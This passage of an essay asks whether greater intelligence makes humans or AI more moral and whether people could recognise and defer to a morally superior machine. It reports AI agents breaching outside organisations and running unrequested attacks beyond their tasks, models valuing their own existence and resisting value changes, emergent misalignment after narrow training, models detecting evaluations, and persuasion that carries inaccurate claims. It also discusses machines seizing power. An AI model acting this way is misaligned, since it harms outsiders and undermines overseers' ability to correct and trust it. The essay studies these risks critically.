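Experiments can reveal more about motives. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) gave students an intelligence test and sorted them into groups with higher and lower scores, without telling them why. The students then played several games for money, including the prisoner's dilemma that Axelrod had used in his tournaments. In that game, each player earned 48 units if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other earned 12.

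After every round there was a 75 per cent chance of another with the same partner, so an average of three more rounds followed. A player who defected gained 2 units immediately, but lost an average of 69 units later if the partner then refused to cooperate again.

The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups began by cooperating at similar rates. Cooperation then rose to between 80 and 90 per cent in the higher-scoring groups but stayed at around 40 per cent in the lower-scoring groups. Much of the difference arose because players in the lower-scoring groups were more likely to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. The higher-scoring groups were also, if anything, more consistent in punishing defectors.

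The students did not seem to differ in moral motivation. Afterwards, both groups were about equally likely to agree that they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. When the chance of another round was only 50 per cent, cooperation was similarly low in both kinds of group, apart from one unusual high-scoring session. In games where breaking an agreement brought no immediate gain, both kinds of group kept to it about equally well.

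This is good evidence for one part of Hall's argument. More intelligent people were better at giving up a small gain now for a larger one later, and everyone in their group benefited. The result is also evidence of the argument's limit, because the advantage depended on future gains worth protecting. The players also had equal power to retaliate, which people might not have against a superintelligence.

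The results for mixed groups are more encouraging. Students with lower scores cooperated more and earned more when they played alongside students with higher scores, and the two groups' earnings tended to converge, so the more intelligent players do not seem to have exploited the others. But nobody in these groups knew who was more intelligent. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, reports an experiment in which players did know. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because the more intelligent players trusted less able partners less. In a second game, players had to agree on whose preferred outcome to choose, and the more intelligent ones tried to force their own when the two outcomes differed little in what they paid each player. This experiment is the closer parallel to a superintelligent machine, which would presumably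 know that it was more capable than the people it dealt with.

### Do ethics professors behave better?

If moral knowledge improves conduct, people who study ethics for a living should behave better than their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 professors of ethics, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments at American universities. They asked the professors what they thought was right and how they behaved, and checked the reported behavior where possible.

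| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think regularly eating the meat of mammals is bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Ate it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Think giving a tenth of one's income to charity is good | 89% | 85% | 73% |
| Average share of income given, among those who gave | 3.7% | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| Replies to three emails that seemed to come from students | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
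| Overall score for good conduct, out of 7 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

The ethicists held stricter views, but their conduct was about the same as everyone else's. They did better on one measure, with 27 per cent saying they never ate the meat of mammals, compared with 13 per cent of professors outside philosophy. Among women in philosophy born in 1960 or later, 81 per cent thought eating meat was bad, but 38 per cent had eaten it at their last evening meal, nearly the same share as everyone else in the survey.

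Most of the conduct in the table is self-reported, which is a weakness. The researchers wrote the student emails themselves so they could compare what professors said with what they did. Of 122 professors who claimed to answer every student email and received all three of the researchers' emails, only 31 per cent replied to all three. Some professors said later that they had taken the question to mean emails from students whose names they recognised.

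Schwitzgebel and Rust leave several explanations open. Moral reflection may have no effect on conduct, or it may make people better in some ways and worse in others, for instance by giving them excuses. Ethicists might also have behaved worse than average without moral reflection. The study does not test Hall's claim directly, because it compares people by moral training rather than intelligence. But at least if studying ethics affects machines as it affects professors, the study makes it harder to believe that a machine would behave well simply because it had read all of moral philosophy.

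### Models as moral advisers

AI models already do well when people judge their moral explanations. In an early study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 299 American adults pairs of explanations of why an act was right or wrong, one written by a person and the other by OpenAI's GPT-4. Without knowing which was which, the participants rated GPT-4's answers higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When they later guessed which answers came from a computer, they did better than chance, possibly because GPT-4's answers seemed too good to be a person's.

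In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared advice from a later model, GPT-4o, with that of an expert, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes "The Ethicist" column for the *New York Times*. In a study with 50 dilemmas, 900 Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

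Both studies measure how good the answers seemed to members of the public. Developers train models partly by rewarding answers that people like, which is close to rewarding high ratings. A clear and sympathetic explanation can also support a bad conclusion.

Other tests have looked for faults that such ratings could miss. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how models and people responded to the same dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. But they had a stronger preference for doing nothing, and most of them tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether to report a friend and when asked whether to keep quiet. The researchers traced these biases to the training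 that turns a raw language model into a chatbot, which suggests that training meant to make models agreeable and safe can damage their moral judgement.

Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested AI models' moral reasoning as well as their verdicts. In *MoReBench*, they collected 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria that experts thought good reasoning should meet, such as noticing who would be harmed. Neither a model's size nor its scores in mathematics, programming and science predicted how well it did. This counts against the simplest version of the idea that moral understanding comes automatically with general ability. It is less of a problem for Hall, who thought morality had to be learned.

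### Preferences that grow more coherent

Good moral advice does not show what a model would choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between hundreds of pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving someone's life. They checked whether a single ranking of the outcomes could explain all of a model's choices. No ranking can do so if the model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A.

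Small models often made inconsistent choices. The choices of more capable models fitted a single ranking much better, as if the models had something like values of their own. This resembles the coherence that Petersen hoped would lead a machine towards ethics. But some of the coherent preferences were objectionable. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own existence above the welfare of some people. More capable models were also more opposed to having their values changed.

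If these results are right, greater ability makes a model's preferences more coherent without making them better, as one would expect from the orthogonality thesis. But the models had to choose between two lives and could not call them equal in worth, so a slight habit in answering could look like a moral view. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the preferences models express in surveys can change a great deal with the format of the question. The growing coherence is therefore better established than any particular exchange rate between lives. It is also unclear how well such choices predict what a model does when working on a task.

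### Narrow training and broad misconduct

Training a model on one task can also change its conduct on unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not told about. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, such as saying that machines should enslave people, while the original model never did.

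Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had requested it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. It mattered whether the examples showed someone deceiving a user or helping one, and the model seems to have learned something closer to a character than a skill.

This counts against the view that an intelligent system will keep its good values whatever happens to it. The training presumably left the model's knowledge of ethics intact, but the model behaved much worse afterward. In a later version of the work, published in *Nature*, the newer and more capable GPT-4.1 gave such answers about half the time, so greater ability did not protect it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, researchers at OpenAI (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) restored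 good behavior by training an affected model on only a few hundred harmless examples. A character that can be restored so easily is probably not very deeply rooted, whether it is good or bad.

### Do more capable models stay within their instructions?

By 2026 models were doing long tasks with real tools, and evidence about their conduct came increasingly from their actions. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, and concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests that people had set up wrongly (Anadolu Agency, July 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

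Incidents like these do not show whether more capable models behave worse, because nobody gives weak models the same opportunities. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute offers a better comparison. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reported that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on simulated targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's safeguards against cyberattacks were switched off for the test.

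The comparison is worrying, but it doesn't separate willingness from skill. The figures could have looked much the same if both models had attempted the attack in 30 per cent of runs and the older one had usually failed. The distinction hardly matters to a victim, since a model with unchanged motives does more harm as it becomes more competent.

Later in September, OpenAI shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do. The decision suggests that OpenAI's tests did not show obedience improving dependably with ability.

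These models went beyond their instructions while pursuing the task, to the detriment of outsiders. A moral machine might disobey an order to do something cruel, but there is no sign that these models were refusing on principle. Their behavior is closer to Bostrom's account of a machine that treats people as obstacles than to Hall's account of one that has outgrown human faults.

### How far can the evidence stretch?

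The human studies cover a narrow range of intelligence, and nothing supports extending their results to minds far beyond it. Extending the Swedish results upwards gives a man 30 IQ points above average about a 1 per cent risk of a conviction for violence, and a far more intelligent mind almost none. But the most intelligent people in Sweden still have human emotions, depend on other people for nearly everything, and can go to prison. A superintelligence might differ from them in all of these ways, and any of them could be why intelligent people commit less crime.

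AI models pose a different problem because their developers train them to give approved answers. A model may condemn cruelty because it understands why cruelty is wrong or because training rewarded it for saying so. Newer models also tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training, so either could explain a better record. Frisell and colleagues dealt with a similar difficulty by comparing brothers from the same home. Researchers could do the equivalent for AI by giving models of very different ability the same moral training, then testing how they behave when they could gain from behaving badly.

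Even that test would work only if the models could not tell they were being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use far better than chance, though not yet as well as people could. A system far more intelligent than its testers would probably be better than they are at telling the two apart, and its good conduct in a test would then be weak evidence of how it would act elsewhere.

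## How could humans recognise a morally superior machine, and should they defer to it?

Many ancient Greeks thought slavery was acceptable. If a machine had told them it was a grave wrong, they would probably have concluded that the machine was broken. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, ask what would have happened if Archimedes had built a long-lasting artificial mind with a fixed version of the Greek moral code. The machine would have gone on accepting slavery long after people had rejected it or, if it was powerful enough, might have stopped them from rejecting it.

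People today are probably in a similar position to Archimedes. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect future civilisations to find wrongs in ours that we do not recognise as moral problems. They may come to see compulsory schooling as child abuse, or think it abusive to let children leave school at 18. To solve his problem, Archimedes needed a machine that could change its moral views and distinguish an improvement from a mere change. Making the machine's values unstable would not have worked, because most random changes to a moral code are nonsense. An intensified version of Greek ethics would also have failed, since a machine could have been braver and more loyal to its city than any Greek and still have kept slaves.

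Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the problem to chess. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, could not predict its moves but had good reason to expect that those moves would tend to win. A builder might similarly have grounds to trust a machine's ethics without being able to predict its judgements. But a strange chess move can be judged by the result of the game, because players agree on what checkmate is, whereas people have no agreed way to tell who has won a moral argument. Bostrom and Yudkowsky accept that we would first have to begin to understand the structure of ethical questions as we already understand that of chess.

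### Why agreement is a poor test

Suppose that 100 yes-or-no moral questions have correct answers, and that people get 90 of them right without knowing which ten they have wrong. Three machines answer the same questions:

| Machine | Correct answers | Answers that agree with ours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Makes no mistakes | 100 | 90 |
| Copies our views | 90 | 100 |
| Shares our ten mistakes and adds ten more | 80 | 90 |

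If we judged the machines by how often they agreed with us, we would choose the one that copies us, and we could not tell the best machine from the worst, because each disagrees with us ten times. The studies in which people preferred a model's moral advice to a human expert's have a similar weakness, since people tend to like advice that fits what they already believe.

Extensive disagreement can be evidence that a machine is wrong. If we are right about 90 of 100 moral questions, a machine that disagrees with us on 60 of them must be wrong on at least 50. But this conclusion depends on our assumption about how often we are right, and a confident ancient Greek would have assumed the same about himself.

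### What could count as evidence?

A machine could earn some trust by doing well on moral questions that people have since settled. The fact that today's models condemn slavery proves little, because they were trained on modern writing about it. A fairer test would be to train a model only on writing from before, say, 1700 and see whether it condemned slavery and gave good reasons. Success would suggest that the model could recognise moral progress, although some writers in its training data might already have opposed slavery. The test could not reveal moral mistakes that we still make, because we would decide which questions were settled.

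Reasons that people can check for themselves are better evidence. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) quotes Singer on what he would want to know before deciding whether to eat meat, including how much animals can suffer, how farmers raise and slaughter them, and how a vegetarian diet affects human health. People can investigate all of these without trusting a machine's moral judgement. If a surprising verdict depends on one of our factual beliefs being false, we can test that belief. We have much less evidence for judging a verdict that depends on an unfamiliar moral principle, or on an argument too long for anyone to follow.

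Consistency is useful mainly for ruling machines out. A model that answers "no" however someone words a moral question is clearly unreliable, but a consistent model can still have bad values, as a consistent slave owner does. Good behaviour when nobody is watching would be strong evidence of sincerity, particularly if it put the machine at a disadvantage, but sincerity doesn't guarantee good values either. A sincere machine with ancient Greek values would return runaway slaves whether or not anybody was watching.

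It is also hard to test how a machine behaves when unobserved, because leading models can often detect when they are being evaluated. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that nobody can check a general system's behaviour in every situation, so people must verify what the system is trying to do. Until engineers can read a language model's goals from its weights, it makes sense to be more suspicious of moral advice that would give the machine or its owner more power.

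### Why being convinced is weak evidence

Listening to a machine's arguments is a poor way to recognise that it is morally superior if it can also argue well for false claims. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it by text for about 14 minutes. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or a machine.

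The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and were paid to prepare. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, a conversation with a debater moved people's views by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and a conversation with an AI by about 13. The debaters later practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, but this did not significantly improve their results.

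The AI seems to have won mainly by giving people more information. It wrote almost 300 words per reply with hardly any delay, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the same length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it would be better than the number of accurate claims did. People who heard a larger share of inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had lied.

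The better a machine is at defending falsehoods, the less you learn from finding it convincing. Suppose you think a moral claim is as likely to be true as false. An ordinary speaker would convince you of it 60 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent if it were false. If that speaker convinces you, the chance that the claim is true rises to 75 per cent. A brilliant speaker might convince you 90 per cent of the time if the claim were true and 80 per cent if it were false. Being convinced would then raise the chance only to about 53 per cent.

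These experiments tested opinions about policy rather than deepest moral beliefs, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade. An honest adviser could use its abilities to explain both sides. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with bad aims could use persuasion on its auditors.

The AI's effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers surveyed again five to ten months later. Waiting before acting on a machine's advice is therefore a sensible precaution, especially if people use the time to check its claims.

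### Hall's mentor

Hall hoped that moral machines would teach people ethics as they might teach them science, and would each be "an insightful mentor". He also warned that people might find themselves "the worst of creatures, by our very own definitions of the good". He thought that if humans were the least honest and most selfish thinking beings, machines might refuse to deal with them, and humans would deserve it.

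The phrase "our very own definitions" makes Hall's case easier than Archimedes's. A Greek who valued honesty could recognise a machine that was more honest than he was. We could likewise discover that a machine kept its promises better than we do, and try to follow its example without changing our standards. We would find it much harder to recognise a machine as superior if it told us that our standards were wrong.

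Hall's hope also depends on people choosing the right machines to learn from. He expected many machines to be selfish or worse, and he promised rewards for associating with the best of them. A manipulative machine would have good reason to pose as one of the best. People could test a machine's scientific claims by experiment, but they would have fewer ways to tell whether its ethical teaching was false.

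### An adviser that starts from your own values

Giubilini and Savulescu propose a more modest machine, an artificial moral adviser that would help people live up to values they already hold. It could tell someone who cares about the environment which bin to use for a paper cup, or someone who cares about animals which restaurant buys from humane farms. The adviser would ask about the user's principles, gather the facts and rank the options. People could also choose a ready-made version, such as one that Catholic experts designed for Catholics.

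Giubilini and Savulescu's proposed moral adviser adapts the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows all the non-moral facts and is impartial, calm and consistent. Firth's observer would give everybody the same verdict, but the adviser would base its advice on each user's own principles, which leaves the user in charge.

An adviser that works from its user's own principles would help a psychopath as readily as a saint. Giubilini and Savulescu therefore propose that a panel of experts add "moral filters" to stop it from recommending, for example, killing or stealing. But a panel of respected ancient Greeks would have seen no need for a filter against slavery. The adviser might have told a slave owner how to treat his slaves according to his principles, without questioning whether he should own them.

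Giubilini and Savulescu offer a partial answer in suggesting that surprising advice can make people reconsider their principles. Someone who asks how to do the most good might be told to give away half their income. They might decide to give a third, or abandon the principle that led to the advice. This is a good way to find conflicts among a person's values, but it cannot expose a mistake that is consistent with everything else the person believes. Giubilini and Savulescu also suggest that the adviser could eventually become a persuader, which would bring back the problem of machines that can make false claims convincing.

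### Taking moral views on trust

Suppose people did know that a machine's moral judgement was reliable. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagines an app that answers moral questions as easily as a map app gives directions. Few people object to relying on the map, but many philosophers are uneasy about moral deference, which means accepting a moral view because somebody else holds it. *A plea for moral deference* lists words they have used for it, including "unacceptable" and "fishy".

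Alison Hills developed one of the main objections to moral deference in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009). According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, she holds that someone who defers cannot be acting in a morally worthy way. Hills distinguishes moral knowledge from moral understanding, which for her includes the ability to explain why an act is wrong and to draw further conclusions. A nurse who refuses to deceive a patient only because an app forbids it has done the right thing, but may not know what to do in the next case if the app is unavailable. *Moral Testimony* (Hills 2013) also discusses the worry that trusting others on moral questions could damage a person's character.

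*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* disputes the distinction between moral knowledge and moral understanding. It argues that moral understanding is simply the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's account leaves out what people learn from their own experience. A 2013 blog post, *testimony and moral understanding*, grants that trusting someone gives us knowledge without understanding, but denies that this makes it bad to trust a reliable source.

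That reply is convincing when other people would suffer if we refused to listen. If a Greek had freed his slaves only because an oracle told him to, he might have deserved little credit, but the slaves would have been free. Hills's objection is a good reason to ask a machine for explanations and to keep practising moral judgement. It is a much weaker reason to ignore a machine we know to be reliable, although finding out whether a machine is reliable is the harder problem.

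### Aiming at what people would want, or at what is right

The remaining proposals would build moral progress into the machine's goal. Muehlhauser and Helm illustrate the need for this with a genie that enforces whatever moral theory you give it, literally and forever. If you told it to minimise suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. They favour an approach like Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, "coherent extrapolated volition". The machine would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and rely on the points where those wishes agreed.

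This proposal takes into account people's desires about their own desires. Muehlhauser and Helm give the example of a sociopath who reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help others. The proposal also allows for moral progress. A Greek who believed that some people were naturally fit only to be slaves might have rejected slavery if he had known more about them.

But another Greek might have known all the facts and still not cared. The result would also depend on whether the machine consulted the slaves or only the citizens. Muehlhauser and Helm acknowledge that nobody knows whose values to include, which method to use or how far people's values would converge. Reasonable methods could lead to different moralities, and choosing among them would be a moral decision that people had to make without the machine's help. People would also have to trust the machine's report of what their wiser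 selves wanted.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered asking the machine to do whatever is morally right and to work out for itself what that is. Human wishes would then not be the final standard, so the machine could have corrected even a Greek who knew the facts and did not care. This approach might fail if there are no moral truths to find. If there are, doing what is right could require sacrificing humanity, as in Bostrom's example, where the right thing to do is to fill the universe with as much pleasure as possible. He also considered having the machine do what people would want on reflection, as long as it was morally permissible. That would give people's interests more weight, but they would still have to trust the machine to know what was permissible.

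### Trust takes time

How much people should defer depends partly on how long they have had to test the machine. Suppose it makes a serious moral mistake in one decision out of a hundred. People would need to check about 300 decisions to have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one mistake, assuming they could recognise it. At ten careful reviews a week, that would take 30 weeks. If a new system replaced the old one every month, they would be testing the seventh or eighth system by the end, and the first system's record might not apply to it.

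In a soft takeoff, people could give machines more responsibility gradually, starting with advice that is easy to check and decisions that are easy to reverse. They could judge the results years later. A hard takeoff might not even leave time to wait for persuasion to wear off. Hackenburg and colleagues ran some of their follow-up surveys ten months after the conversations, while *AI 2027* puts only about nine months between automated coding and superintelligence.

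It took generations of argument to turn most people against slavery, and it might take as long to establish whether a machine's moral judgements were right. If a machine became powerful before anyone could test it, people might not have a real choice about whether to defer. The safest course would be to limit its power but still ask for its advice. If the machine were morally superior, people would then go on committing wrongs that it could have prevented. But they could still decide to defer later, whereas they might never be able to take back power from a machine they had trusted by mistake.

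A morally superior machine would probably understand why people wanted to wait before deferring to it. Its patience would not prove much, however, because a dangerous machine would also have reason to be patient while it was too weak to overpower them. Impatience would also be hard to interpret, since a good machine might object that people were dying during the delay. It could make that objection openly and still let people decide. A machine that tried to take power without their consent would require them to trust its ethics when they had the least opportunity to check them.
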